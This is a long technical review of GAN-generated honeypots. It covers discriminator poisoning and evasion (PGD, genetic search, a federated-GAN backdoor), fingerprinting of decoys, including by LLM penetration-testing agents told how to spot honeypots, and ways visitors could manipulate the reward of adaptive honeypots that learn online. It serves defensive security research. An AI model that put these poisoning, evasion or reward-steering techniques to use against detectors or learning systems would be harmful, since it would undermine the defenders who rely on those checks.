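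Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment independently. *Security of Generative Adversarial Networks*, a master's thesis on the same attack, adds that current countermeasures probably cannot protect differentially private GANs. Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can influence a model. A builder who trains on the organisation's own inventory might want that limit so that decoys don't reveal real machines.

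Related work also shows that corrupting a discriminator by other methods can spoil a generator. Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, studied hospitals that jointly train a GAN without sharing their images. A malicious participant adds a small patch to its own images, and its local discriminator overfits to the patch. This corrupts the local generator, and the damage spreads when the server averages all the participants' generators. An earlier version, *Backdoor Attack is a Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022), reports that patches smaller than 0.5% of the image were enough. Faisal and Jhuma's single-image experiment was closer to the Monkey-Wrench Attack. They trained their extra network to make the discriminator misjudge altered images, though they used their own measure of success.

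### From pixels to machines

PGD depends on small changes, such as making a pixel slightly darker. A machine configuration doesn't allow them, because each port in the HoneyGAN Pots grid has one service or another. In *SAGE-5GC*, Manca, Scano and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem with mobile network traffic. They consider PGD generally infeasible there because it produces packets with invalid fields and contradictory settings, which the network would reject.

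Attackers can search through valid options instead. Manca and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the fields an attacker controls and keeps the variants that score best. The attack substantially reduced detection and required no knowledge of the model's internal workings. The HoneyGAN Pots grid would be easy to search this way. Each of its 30 ports has at most 31 alternative services and 31 alternative products, so there are at most 1,860 ways to change one entry. A program could score them all on a practice discriminator, keep the best and repeat.

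However, each change is large and easy to read. An analyst will see a database on a port that normally carries web traffic, whereas PGD noise in an image can be hard to interpret. A few changes also have limited effect on a WGAN-GP's score, because the gradient penalty discourages the score from changing by more than the distance between two records. In the image experiment, PGD could move an image by up to half the largest possible distance. Replacing the service and product on one port moves a configuration by less than a fifth of the largest possible distance. The attacker can gain influence by changing more ports, but the machine then looks stranger. The penalty enforces its limit only approximately, so these distances are a rough guide to the attacker's influence.

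The malformed images in the Monkey-Wrench Attack have no exact equivalent either. A barely trained generator's raw output would usually contain fractions instead of zeros and ones. The attacker would have to round it to a valid configuration, and the rounded version might score quite differently.

Building the fake host is less of an obstacle, because it serves no other purpose and its operator chooses every response it sends. Disguised malicious traffic must still carry out its attack, and the attacker often controls only part of what the detector sees. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises research in which attackers hid real attacks on a water-treatment system by altering an average of 2.87 of its 12 monitored sensors. The operator of a fake host has less control over product identifiers, because the scanning service's software often assigns them. At the scale of the image experiments,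 the main difficulty is the cost of running about 42,000 hosts.

### How much the attacker must know

The HoneyGAN Pots paper publishes most of what an attacker needs to build a substitute, or surrogate, discriminator. Practising on the surrogate works only if the original makes similar mistakes. To measure how often that happens with network intrusion detectors, Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, altered records of malicious traffic with eight methods, including PGD, to fool one neural network, then tested the altered records on 14 other models.

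On average, the 15 models detected 87% of attacks, but only 67% once the test data included the altered records. The effect varied widely between models. Detection by a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, fell from 97% to 65%, while detection by a second neural network fell only from 91% to 80%. Similarity between models therefore doesn't reliably predict whether an attack will transfer. Alatawi changed numerical features directly and didn't check whether real traffic could produce the altered values, so the figures may overstate the threat.

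None of the 15 models was a GAN discriminator, which could be a harder target during training. The surrogate is already trained, but the victim's discriminator starts from random weights and changes at every step. It also receives the planted records labelled as real from the start, so it may score them differently from how the attacker intended.

Attackers who plant records in scan data also get little feedback. Manca and colleagues assume the attacker can see the detector's scores and keep adjusting, but someone running fake hosts usually learns nothing until decoys appear, perhaps months later. A builder should therefore not return scores or rejection reasons to anyone who submits data. Keeping the port list and encoding private also makes an attacker's surrogate model less accurate, though the attacker may guess them from the decoys.

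### Reusing a discriminator as a filter

A trained discriminator is limited as a filter for false records because it has learned to recognise only those that its own generator produced. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018) warns that a discriminator is "not a generalized detector of weird things" and is useful only if the generator's output resembles the anomalies the defender expects.

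Even with the best possible discriminator, the filter can rate a planted machine as more real than a genuine one. This discriminator's score is D* = p_r/(p_r + p_g), so a genuine configuration that the generator has learned perfectly scores 0.5, while a planted configuration that was in the training data but that the generator failed to learn scores 1. If the generator did learn the planted configuration, both would score 0.5. Records new to both networks have no defined score. A WGAN-GP discriminator has a similar weakness, because it too learns only to separate its training data from its own generator's output.

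Training a GAN until its generator is good makes its discriminator a worse filter. *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) explains that the generator's early output is almost random, so the discriminator learns a loose boundary around normal data. The boundary tightens as the generator improves, but in the final phase the discriminator's scores approach 0.5 everywhere and detection deteriorates. The paper's remedy is to train the generator to keep producing abnormal data. A honeypot builder wants the generator to produce realistic data, so one training run is unlikely to provide both the best decoys and the best filter. *ALGAN* (2022) likewise notes that discriminators trained only on normal data are poor at identifying anomalies.

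Smutny (2025), in *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators*, tested discriminators as filters for incoming training images. Each discriminator learned one handwritten digit from 1,000 clean examples. Most gave their own digit higher scores than other digits, though often with some overlap. The discriminator for 4 gave higher scores to 1s and 9s than to 4s, so it would have let mislabelled images of those digits through. The equivalent for a honeypot would be a filter for one storage device that gives higher scores to another maker's similar product.

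The discriminators did better on images of the right digit with added perturbations. All of them caught every altered image once the perturbation reached a strength of 0.2 to 0.3. Smutny got this result by setting the threshold at the average score of clean images, which rejects about half of all clean data if the scores are spread evenly around the average. Smutny considers false alarms a minor problem because a person can review them, but a scan with hundreds of thousands of records would produce too many to review easily. Smutny recommends discriminators only as a first layer of defence.

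### Discriminators as traffic detectors

Some security systems use discriminators to detect attacks in network traffic or sensor data, and a honeypot operator might do the same with visitors' traffic. *Integration of AI in Cybersecurity* (2026) describes MAD-GAN, which combines the discriminator's score with a measure of how well the generator can reproduce the data. This measure helps because it doesn't depend on the discriminator's judgement.

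Piplai, Chukkapalli and Joshi (2020), in *NAttack!*, show that a discriminator used alone can be fooled. They trained one to classify security alerts from 26 features, with a generator supplying extra examples of attacks. It detected just over 90% of real attacks. They then used its gradients to adjust 1,000 attack records in 500 tiny steps, and it classified 96% of the adjusted records as harmless. The paper's settings limit the change in any feature to 0.025 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the paper prints this limit as 0.0025.

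Piplai and colleagues then kept the most influential features fixed, as if the defender were monitoring them. The attack's success rate fell to 72% with one feature fixed, 60% with two and 41% with three. Training against a generator had not made the discriminator robust to deliberate attack. But the attacker had full access to the model, and the study didn't check whether real network events could produce the altered records.

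More recent results look better for the defender. In *Adaptive active-defense hardening of ML-based NIDS against RL-driven adversaries*, Ioannou, Christophorou and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train attackers, rewarding them for changes that got malicious traffic past a detector. Every detector that stayed fixed, including a GAN-based one, eventually missed almost all malicious traffic, although overall accuracy stayed high because most traffic was harmless. But a separate WGAN-GP discriminator, screening traffic before the main detector, caught an average of 96.9% of the altered traffic.

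The attackers had little reason to avoid that screen, because they earned a bonus of 5 points for fooling the main detector and lost only 1 point if the screen flagged them. An attacker focused mainly on evading the screen might do much better against it. Ioannou and colleagues describe the results as evidence from a controlled setting, not proof that the system is ready for real networks.

### Which countermeasures help

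**Adversarial training** adds PGD-altered examples to the discriminator's training so that small changes affect its scores less. It can also make GAN training more stable, but *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* (2020) found that using it in the generator's updates made training fail, because the generator needs an undistorted signal from the discriminator. Adversarial training is moderately slower than ordinary training. In *Adversarial symmetric GANs* (2019), one pass through the data took 26.4 or 30.6 seconds, depending on the version, compared with 19.8 seconds for ordinary training.

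Rudavskyy and Miri cite earlier work in which adversarial training failed against stronger PGD attacks. Adversarial training is also poorly suited to defending against planted machines, because it teaches the discriminator to ignore small changes. A planted configuration is a valid record labeled "real", so the discriminator will still learn to treat it as genuine.

Regularisation, which restricts how sharply scores can change, has a similar weakness. WGAN-GP already uses a form of it, the gradient penalty, yet was the most vulnerable type in the Monkey-Wrench experiment. Rudavskyy and Miri add that stronger regularisation may keep the GAN from training properly.

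Using several discriminators makes it harder to exploit one network's peculiarities. *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that averaging the anomaly scores from several generators and discriminators improved detection, but did not test this against poisoning. Discriminators that learn from the same poisoned scan will all learn that the planted records are real. Training them on data from different sources should help more, because an attacker would then have to plant records in each source.

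Alatawi combined an ensemble with adversarial training and reduced the average share of altered records that passed as harmless from 41% to 3%. The ensemble had trained on examples of the same eight attack methods used in the test, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a new method.

A honeypot builder with several data sources could also adapt Jin and Li's defence, in which a server compares the training losses that participants report and gives less weight to participants whose losses are repeatedly unusual. The builder could track the discriminator's average loss separately for each hosting provider or scanning service. An unusual pattern might come from a genuine but uncommon group of machines, so the builder should check the data before removing any of it.

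The most promising option is a separate filter that never trains the generator. If the generator learns from the filter's scores, it will learn to exploit the filter's mistakes, and a high score will no longer be independent evidence of quality. The builder should train the filter on the trusted reference set, keep it private, and include examples of the false data it is likely to receive, such as known honeypots and genuine configurations with some of their services swapped. *counter adversarial training data distribution validation* goes further and trains a filter against a generator of poisoned samples, which tries to avoid detection while causing the largest possible error in a classifier trained on its output. A honeypot builder would have to replace classifier error with another measure of harm, such as how often a planted configuration appears among the decoys.

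A separate model can work well against attacks that it was built to detect. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), two such detectors scored at least 0.99 on every measure when tested on altered traffic from household devices. The system they protected did not use a GAN, and a honeypot filter would have far fewer verified examples to learn from. Before relying on such a detector, the builder should test it on verified rare devices and on false configurations tuned against a surrogate. If it rejects most of the rare devices or accepts most of the false configurations, simple rules and manual review of unusual records are safer.

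## Testing decoys against the checks attackers run

A decoy can pass the discriminator and still be easy to recognise, because the discriminator checks only the features the builder encoded. An intruder can also time a machine's replies, send it unusual requests and compare it with its neighbours. In a 2026 experiment, AI agents that knew the published signs of common honeypots recognised 97% of them. Builders therefore need to test deployed decoys alongside real machines, using detectors that were not used in training.

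### What the discriminator misses

The HoneyGAN Pots grid covers only a small part of what an intruder can observe about a running decoy.

| What an intruder can observe | In the HoneyGAN Pots grid? | What determines it on a running decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system, services and products on 30 common ports | Yes | The generator |
| Wording of greetings, certificates, web pages | No | Templates in the honeypot program |
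| Response times and packet header values | No | The honeypot program and the computer it runs on |
| Replies to odd or repeated requests | No | The honeypot program |
| Real effects of a command, such as a download | No | The honeypot program, which may only pretend to carry it out |
| Repetition from one host to the next | No, because the discriminator scores one configuration at a time | The variety of the generator's output |

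A little probability theory describes the gap. Let P be the distribution of everything an intruder can observe about real machines, and Q the same for decoys. If the intruder faces equal numbers of each, the best possible test has an accuracy of

$$\tfrac12\left(1+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\right),\qquad\text{where}\qquad \mathrm{TV}(\phi(P),\phi(Q))\le\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of observations. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The encoding φ discards part of each observation, so it can reduce the distance between the two distributions but never increase it. If decoys and real machines match perfectly after encoding, the discriminator does no better than chance. But suppose the encoding discards reply times, and 90% of the decoys take longer than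 some threshold to reply, while only 5% of the real machines do. An intruder who timed the replies would then be right 92.5% of the time.

Timing is a concern for HoneyGAN Pots because its decoys ran on Honeyd. Bridges and colleagues describe earlier research that identified Honeyd with high accuracy because the delays on its simulated network links could differ from real ones by an order of magnitude. Gabrys and colleagues did not measure timing in HoneyGAN Pots. A better generator wouldn't have helped, because it doesn't control how fast Honeyd replies.

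Replacing the GAN with a language model solves only some of these problems. Bridges and colleagues conclude that language models can write varied and believable replies, but cannot hide a computer's network characteristics or reproduce realistic timing. The models also cannot make a simulated command have real effects. An intruder can test for this by telling the decoy to contact a server the intruder controls and checking whether the connection arrives.

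Some of the repetition among decoys comes from the generator. Gabrys and colleagues' sample of 500 generated configurations contained only 295 distinct ones, so at least 205 pairs matched exactly. A fleet of 50 decoys drawn from that sample would contain at least two matching pairs on average. Identical machines can be normal, since companies often install the same software on hundreds of computers, but two identical copies of an unusual storage device in a small office would be harder to explain. The discriminator could not have learned this difference because it was never given information about which machines share a network. Gabrys and colleagues leave the configurations of neighbouring machines to future work.

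### A discriminator standing in for an eavesdropper

GanFlow, the system in Zhu's 2024 dissertation, adds fake traffic between decoy clients and decoy servers. It relies on the discriminator more explicitly, because during training the discriminator stands in for an intruder who controls a network switch and silently reads the traffic passing through it.

GanFlow learns from network flow records, which summarize connections, including their start time, duration, addresses, ports, and number of packets and bytes. GANs handle categories such as addresses badly, so a separate network first turns each record into a list of continuous numbers. The GAN, a WGAN with a gradient penalty, learns to generate similar lists, and a decoder turns these into flow records. A controller then sets when the decoy clients connect and how much they send. The discriminator receives only the encoded lists, not packets.

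Zhu trained the system on a week of traffic between ten clients and one file server. The traffic came from CIDDS-001, a public dataset whose creators used Python scripts to imitate the staff of a small business. The "real" behaviour was therefore simulated too, and probably more regular than that of actual employees.

Zhu tested GanFlow's output by averaging each client's bytes, packets and durations over five-hour periods and comparing the real and generated averages with t-tests. The p-values ranged from 0.22 to 0.97 for the ten clients and from 0.91 to 0.99 for the timing of the server's traffic. Zhu took the lack of statistically significant differences as evidence that GanFlow imitates real hosts effectively.

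This is weak evidence. A high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, and a week contains 34 five-hour periods, too few to reveal small differences. The t-test also compares only averages, so a decoy that sent the same average-sized flow all day could pass it, though an eavesdropper would notice the monotony at once. Zhu removed rare, very large flows before testing, including ten flows of 109,827 packets from one client. If the generator never produces such bursts, their absence could reveal the decoys.

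Using the discriminator as a stand-in for the eavesdropper assumes that the eavesdropper sees the same features in the same encoding, is no better at spotting patterns, and stops learning when training stops. Zhu cites research showing that even encrypted traffic leaks information through packet lengths and response delays, which the flow records either summarise or omit. The dissertation reports no detection accuracy for the discriminator or any independent detector, and Zhu had not yet tried GanFlow on a realistic network. In the closing chapter, Zhu argues that researchers should judge deception by what attackers see and do, which the GanFlow evaluation did not measure.

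### Fingerprinting on the open internet

Large scans can identify many deployed honeypots. In *Gotta Catch ’em All*, Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis (2023) scanned 2.9 billion internet addresses three times over six months for nine types of open-source honeypot. Their framework checked each candidate's greetings, web pages, certificates, connection set-up and replies to commands, and labelled a host as a honeypot only if it matched on every relevant check. The scans found 21,855 honeypots.

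At least 97% of the decoys found by direct probing were running on default settings. A second method, which used only existing data from Shodan and Censys, found about a third of these decoys and no others. An intruder can therefore identify many more decoys by probing hosts directly than by looking them up.

Nobody has a complete list of the internet's honeypots, so Srinivasa and colleagues could not calculate an error rate. They checked their results against lists of popular websites and found no overlap, and none of the administrators they contacted had reported a mistake before the paper was submitted. Requiring a match on every check reduces false alarms but misses well-disguised honeypots, and the study excluded high-interaction honeypots. Its results therefore indicate how common careless decoys are but do not establish how well careful ones avoid detection.

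A GAN could fix part of this problem by giving each decoy its own configuration, but the remaining clues come from the software underneath. In *Time-to-Lie*, Williams, Edwards and Gardiner (2024) studied one such clue in honeypots that imitate Siemens industrial controllers. Every internet packet carries a time-to-live value, which the operating system sets and each router along the way reduces by one. Linux normally starts at 64 and Windows at 128, while the Siemens devices they measured started at 30, 60 or 255. A "Siemens controller" that starts at 64 may therefore be a honeypot running on Linux.

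Williams and colleagues used ICMP, the protocol behind the ping command, to try to estimate the starting value for 8,410 apparent Siemens devices listed by Shodan, and got usable results for 5,141. Their classifications matched Shodan's honeypot label for 3,176 devices and differed for 1,958. Of those 1,958, 64 displayed known honeypot text that Shodan had missed.

These figures don't support using the check by itself. If Shodan's labels were all correct, the check would have caught 46% of the honeypots and wrongly flagged 35% of the real devices. The 64 cases show that some labels are wrong, but the check also has gaps, because the researchers had never measured the normal starting value for the device models of 842 disputed devices. They recommend combining the check with others. A honeypot operator can remove the clue by changing one Linux setting, but training a GAN on port lists would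 not reveal that the setting needs changing.

### AI agents that know the signs

Fingerprinting a honeypot used to require some expertise, or at least the right tool. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, tested whether a language model could do it from written guidance. They compared two versions of Rouxii, an AI system for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses in a network). Both versions used the same models, tools and procedure, but one received only the raw results of its tools, while the other was also told how to interpret known signs of honeypots.

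The targets were three standard open-source honeypots, none made by a GAN: Cowrie, which imitates a remote-login (SSH) server, Conpot, which imitates industrial controllers, and GasPot, which imitates fuel-tank gauges. The researchers combined these honeypots and one real SSH service into eleven network setups, and ran each setup twelve times with each of three open-weight models of around 30 billion parameters. The study produced 1,544 attack reports, 792 from the two versions of Rouxii and the rest from two existing AI tools.

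| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| All honeypot services | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 16% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 26% | 91% |
| SSH honeypot only | 68% | 98% |
| Real SSH service wrongly called a honeypot | 7 of 142 (4.9%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |

Both versions almost always had the evidence needed to recognise the honeypots. Without guidance, the models usually failed to interpret it correctly, especially for industrial equipment, where they recognised 9 of 648 honeypot services across the three protocols. The two existing tools, which also lacked guidance, did no better overall, at 11% and 16%.

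The guidance behind the 97% result included a rule for classifying honeypots as well as a list of signs, and it covered the same kinds of honeypot that the researchers deployed. The experiment therefore shows that models can apply known fingerprints reliably, but it is much weaker evidence that they can discover new ones. The false-alarm rate comes from repeated visits to a single real service. The tests included no real industrial equipment, so an agent that called every industrial device a honeypot would have scored perfectly on that part of the tests. Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot give a false-alarm rate for industrial devices.

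If the builder of a GAN-based system loads generated configurations into a well-known honeypot program, every decoy may carry that program's published signs, however varied the configurations are. Nobody has yet run this experiment on GAN-made decoys. Builders can't rely on attackers' lack of expertise for protection, because the models in this study were small enough to run locally and needed no special training. Cordeiro and colleagues also showed that an agent can corrupt what a honeypot reports.

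### When suspicion helps the defender

A decoy can still be useful when intruders suspect it. The best evidence comes from the Tularosa study, a controlled experiment with professional red teamers, whom organisations hire to test their networks by attacking them. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes the design, which varied whether decoys were present and whether participants were told that deception might be in use. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses how far the participants got.

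The analysis covered 123 of the 139 participants. Each spent a day attacking an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real hosts. For half the groups, the network also contained 50 decoys that answered scans almost exactly as real hosts did, but every attack on them failed. The table gives two measures of progress. The alerts count attempts to use EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows, against real machines.

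| Group | Participants | Successful exploits reported (average) | EternalBlue alerts (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told of deception | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Participants facing decoys targeted an average of 23 real machines, compared with 32 for those without decoys, and sent 35% of their packets to decoys. Telling participants about deception did not help them avoid it. Those who were told aimed one common attack tool at an average of 3.4 decoys, twice as many as those who weren't, and touched their first decoy after 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think that some went looking for the deception. One participant admitted wasting a lot of time on it.

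*Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) also reports that participants who believed deception was present were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt, and to become frustrated. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues found similar confusion in another controlled experiment, where deception on individual computers stopped participants from completing a data-theft task.

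There is weaker evidence that a warning alone, without decoys, slows attackers. The group that received only a warning reported fewer successes than the control group, but triggered almost the same number of EternalBlue alerts. The statistically significant difference in reported successes was between groups with and without decoys. Decoys made up half the hosts in the networks that had them, a larger share than many organisations would deploy.

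These findings are compatible with the Rouxii results because the two studies gave attackers different knowledge. Tularosa participants heard that there might be deception and had to find it themselves, while Rouxii's informed agents received instructions for recognising it. An attacker who only suspects deception doubts every machine, including the real ones, until they have a reliable test for decoys. The Tularosa results therefore support using decoys that are hard to tell from real machines, but give little reason to rely on decoys with published fingerprints.

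Suspicion made some of the AI agents more cautious. Cordeiro and colleagues asked the agents for their next move twice, the second time after warning them that honeypots were present. When the first answer was to attack, the informed version switched to avoiding the target in 40% of cases, compared with 23% for the uninformed version. These targets included real services, so a warning may sometimes protect real machines too. Decoys can also waste an unprepared agent's time. PentestGPT, one of the two existing tools, reached a verdict on only 38% of the honeypot services, and its longest run took about two and a half hours. Its tools were poorly suited to industrial protocols, so the honeypots account for only part of this result.

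### A recognition test for a decoy fleet

A Checkpot score, the main evidence of realism in HoneyGAN Pots, cannot show whether attackers will recognise a decoy. Checkpot checks one honeypot at a time and gives it points for being set up well, so it does not detect repetition across a fleet. HoneyGAN Pots also reports scores only for generated and copied configurations, not for real machines. The decoys did well if real machines average 500, but both sets are easy to spot if real machines average 900. An average score also doesn't show how many decoys a detector would catch, or how many real machines it would flag by mistake.

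A more useful test has three groups of hosts on the same network:

- decoys with generated configurations
- decoys with configurations copied from real machines, running on the same honeypot program
- real machines offering similar services, as controls

The testers should not know which hosts are generated decoys, copied decoys or real machines. If they recognise generated decoys more often than copied ones, the fault is in the generator. If they recognise both kinds equally often but seldom flag the real machines, the fault is in the honeypot program, and retraining the GAN would not fix it.

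The builder should use several detectors that the generator never trained against. One can be a scanner for known honeypot signatures. Another can be a classifier trained on complete responses and timings from some of the hosts and tested on the rest. A third can be a language-model agent with up-to-date written guidance, as in the Rouxii study. Bridges and colleagues describe a similar tool, Beekeeper, which uses a language model to assess how realistic a honeypot is. In its tests, downloading and using files often exposed decoys. If the budget allows, a human red team should try as well. The builder will probably adjust the decoys after each failure, which fits them to the detectors much as training fits a generator's output to the discriminator. At least one detector should therefore stay out of use until the final test.

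**Behaviour and timing.** Testers should measure delays from where an intruder would be, at different times of day and under different loads. They should compare the full range of values, since matching averages can hide a missing burst or an unnaturally steady rhythm, as in the GanFlow evaluation. They should also check that a change made early in a session persists through it, and that two ways of requesting the same information give the same answer.

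**Duplicates.** The builder should count identical configurations and repeated certificates, names and greetings across all the decoys, then compare the counts with those for an equal number of real hosts on the same network. Office computers may repeat more often than the decoys do, and if so, adding variety would make the decoys stand out.

**Error rates.** Testers should report the share of decoys that each detector recognises, t, separately from the share of real machines that it wrongly flags, f. Overall accuracy can mislead, because a detector that calls everything real would be 90% accurate on a network where one host in ten is a decoy. If decoys make up a share π of all hosts, the chance that a flagged host really is a decoy is

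$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

With one decoy for every nine real machines and the rates from the Rouxii experiment (t = 97%, f = 0.7%), a flagged host has a 94% chance of being a decoy. An intruder who avoided every flagged host would then find only about one decoy in every 300 remaining hosts. For the time-to-live check, with the rates calculated from Shodan's labels (t = 46%, f = 35%), the chance is only 13%, hardly better than the 10% from picking a host at random.

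Small tests can give false reassurance. If a detector recognises none of 30 decoys, the true detection rate could still be as high as 10%, at the 95% confidence level. With 300 decoys, the limit falls to 1%. Both limits assume that the decoys fail independently, which is unlikely when they all run on the same program. One newly published fingerprint could expose all of them, so the builder should repeat the test whenever researchers publish a new one or the honeypot's developers release an update. Few operators seem to keep up with updates. Of the 3,174 Cowrie honeypots that Srinivasa and colleagues found, 17 were running the latest version.

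## Letting attackers' behaviour train the honeypot

An adaptive honeypot learns from its visitors how intruders react to a decoy, which tests before deployment cannot fully show. It varies its replies, records what each visitor does next, and learns to favour the replies that keep intruders connected longer or get them to reveal more of their tools. Because the reward depends on visitors' behaviour, a visitor who knows this can train the honeypot to favour the wrong replies. No published experiment appears to have done this to a GAN-based honeypot, but the published designs allow it, and it would take far less effort than planting false machines in scan data.

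### Learning which replies keep visitors talking

The idea is older than GANs. *Adaptive and self-configurable honeypots* (2011) proposed a high-interaction honeypot that changes its behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn more reward. In *Self Adaptive High Interaction Honeypots Driven by Game Theory*, Wagener, State and colleagues explain that a fixed design is hard to get right because a restrictive honeypot records little activity, while a tolerant one lets attackers reach their goals quickly.

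For internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers, this kind of learning began with IoTCandyJar, which Palo Alto Networks (2017) presented at the Black Hat security conference. Attackers often check a device's model and software version before they send an exploit, the code that takes the device over. A honeypot that answers the check wrongly never records the exploit. In *IoTCandyJar*, Luo, Xu and colleagues set out to learn which answers attackers expect.

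They began with about 18 million requests that low-interaction honeypots had captured, and cut these to fewer than a million. They then sent the remaining requests to real devices on the internet and collected some 2 million responses. A single request could have hundreds or thousands of valid answers, because each device responds in its own way. For the first two weeks, the honeypots chose among the answers at random. After that, three of the five switched to Q-learning, which keeps a value Q(x, a) for giving reply a to request x and updates it after each exchange:

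$$Q(x,a)\leftarrow Q(x,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(x',a')-Q(x,a)\right]$$

Here r is the reward, x′ is the visitor's next request, γ sets how much future rewards count, and α sets how far each exchange moves the value. Luo and colleagues based the reward on the length of the session and made it negative if the visitor sent nothing more. The honeypot usually gives the reply with the highest value but sometimes picks one at random, in case that reply does better.

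A few sessions can change which reply has the highest value. Suppose reply A has a value of 4, reply B has a value of 2, α is 0.1 and the honeypot ignores future rewards. An attacker receives B in three sessions and prolongs each one until it earns a reward of 10. B's value rises to 2.8, then 3.52, then 4.17, which is higher than A's. The attacker would have to wait for B to come up, because until then the honeypot offers it only when picking a reply at random.

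Removing a good reply may be even easier. Luo and colleagues' system can remove replies that lead to negative rewards, and a visitor can cause a negative reward by disconnecting. An attacker could disconnect whenever a convincing reply appeared, using one request each time.

The rewards can be misleading even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Luo and colleagues point out that not every visitor is an attacker. A script that sends the same 20 requests regardless of the replies will give every reply a high reward, so the honeypot learns nothing about which replies are convincing. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that updates in real time may never settle on the best replies.

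### GAN-AIIPot

GAN-AIIPot applies this kind of learning to a GAN. It extends an earlier honeypot that Mfogo, Zemkoho and colleagues (2023) describe in *AIIPot*. The GAN-AIIPot paper has no reliable publication date. The August 2021 date in its page header comes from a standard template, and its reference list includes a web page accessed in October 2024, so this version dates from late 2024 or later.

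The system starts with a database of requests and the responses that devices gave to them. The main source was 17,604 entries from the web interfaces of wireless routers. BERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers representing its meaning, learns from these entries before deployment. The generator produces a similar list, which represents an artificial reply. The best-performing version combines the two:

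$$h=\eta\,h_{\text{generator}}+(1-\eta)\,h_{\text{BERT}}$$

Training starts with BERT's output and gradually raises η so that the generator takes over. The discriminator then classifies the combined reply as expected or unexpected.

The loss that the generator tries to minimise has three terms:

$$L_G=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log D(R)\right]-0.6\,SL(R)-0.4\,PI(R)$$

R is a reply and D(R) is the discriminator's score for it. SL is the session length, counted in exchanges, and PI is the information gained from captured payloads (the malicious code or commands that visitors send). The first term is an ordinary GAN loss. The other two lower the loss when visitors stay longer or send more useful payloads. Mfogo and colleagues describe 0.6 and 0.4 as typical weights.

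The paper does not explain how the last two terms reach the generator. The discriminator's score has a gradient that the generator can follow, but session length has none, because it depends on what a visitor decides to do. Reinforcement learning can get round this with an estimate such as

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\right]$$

where π_θ(a | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives reply a to request x. After each session, the program makes the replies it gave more likely, in proportion to the reward. A builder could instead train another network to predict session length and use that network's gradients. Mfogo and colleagues describe neither method. They also describe the generator in two ways, as a BERT-based system where they define the loss and as a small network fed with noise where they set out the design. It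 is therefore unclear whether the deployed system used these rewards as the formula suggests.

In their description in words, the attacker still has a direct role as the discriminator, rewarding the generator by sending another request or punishing it by ending the session. The model keeps updating while it is online. If a builder used the estimate above to fill the gap, the system would be quite sensitive to unusual visitors, since a session of 100 exchanges would have 100 times as much influence on the weights as a session of one.

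Mfogo and colleagues ran GAN-AIIPot on Google's cloud for 20 days. They compared it with AIIPot and with FirmPot, which learns its replies from device firmware.

| Honeypot | Requests | Addresses | Requests per address | Sessions with one exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-AIIPot | 9,235 | 1,287 | 7.2 | 48% |
| AIIPot | 6,235 | 987 | 6.3 | 54% |
| FirmPot | 2,896 | 687 | 4.2 | 62% |

In GAN-AIIPot, 18% of sessions had seven or more exchanges. This is encouraging, but the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the GAN. GAN-AIIPot attracted nearly twice as many addresses as FirmPot, but visitors can judge a honeypot's replies only after sending a request, so some of the difference may come from when or where each honeypot ran. Mfogo and colleagues also concede that attackers may interact more with a honeypot simply because it is more verbose.

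Such a honeypot learns from little traffic. GAN-AIIPot received about 462 requests a day, so an outsider who added 51 a day would have supplied 10% of the enlarged total. Over the whole deployment, the extra requests would have numbered just over 1,000, which one computer could send in minutes without running any false hosts. Their influence might not be proportional to their number, because it would depend on which replies the attacker received and on how the system turned sessions into updates.

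### When a long session outweighs realism

The loss adds realism and session length, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. The table shows the calculation for two invented replies, using natural logarithms.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's score | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Exchanges | 3 | 8 |
| Payload units | 1 | 0 |
| GAN term | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Session term | −1.80 | −4.80 |
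| Payload term | −0.40 | 0 |
| **Loss** | **−2.09** | **−4.11** |

Training favours B because its loss is lower, even though the discriminator rates it as less realistic and it captured no payload. B would keep its advantage until the discriminator's score for it fell below about 0.07. Each extra exchange lowers the loss by 0.6, enough to offset a 45% fall in that score.

If genuine intruders stay longer after receiving B, it may be the better decoy, whatever score the discriminator gives it. But anyone can keep a session going for eight exchanges. An attacker who finds a reply that no real device would give can keep talking whenever it appears, and the honeypot may start giving that reply to everyone. Its decoys would then be easier to recognise, while the session statistics would look better than before.

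Mfogo and colleagues state a separate condition that replies must stay statistically close to those of real devices. But the loss has no hard limit to enforce this. It relies on the discriminator's score, which session length can outweigh.

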